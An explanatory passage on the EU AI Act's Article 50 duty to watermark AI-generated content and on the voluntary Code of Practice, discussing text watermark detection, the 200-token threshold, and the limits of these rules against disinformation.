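The European Union's AI Act relies on marks added by the provider rather than on detectors that judge style. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with one another, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission, the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's AI labeling rules arrive with a voluntary code* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

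The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, explains how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary. Image and video files can carry signed information about their origin, but plain text cannot, so the code relies on an invisible watermark for text. Companies that sign must also provide a way to detect their marks. The code treats "forensic" detection, which looks for signs of AI in content without relying on a mark, as optional.

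The rules therefore depend on detecting a mark that the company put in the text and can look for. A discriminator's accuracy on a model's text has no bearing on whether this works. A company could comply even if no ordinary classifier could distinguish its model's writing from a person's, because the watermark does not need to be visible in the style. Deleting a few em-dashes would not remove a watermark like Google's, since each deletion disturbs the scores of only the next few words.

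The rules still leave large gaps for disinformation. The code requires a watermark on plain text only above 200 tokens, so most social media comments seem to fall outside the requirement. According to the code, the watermark is less reliable in text above this threshold than in very long text. To compensate, companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts, in which case ordinary readers could not check a suspicious article. An operator who runs an open model on their own computers controls how it draws each word, so they can leave the watermark out.

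Article 50(4) separately requires those who publish AI text to label it if it is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A propagandist posing as a newspaper has a strong incentive to ignore this rule. To enforce it, an authority would first need evidence that a machine wrote the text, such as a watermark or a company's records. Even a correct label would show only how the text was produced, since an accurate summary of a court ruling and an invented story about a president's yachts would carry the same label.
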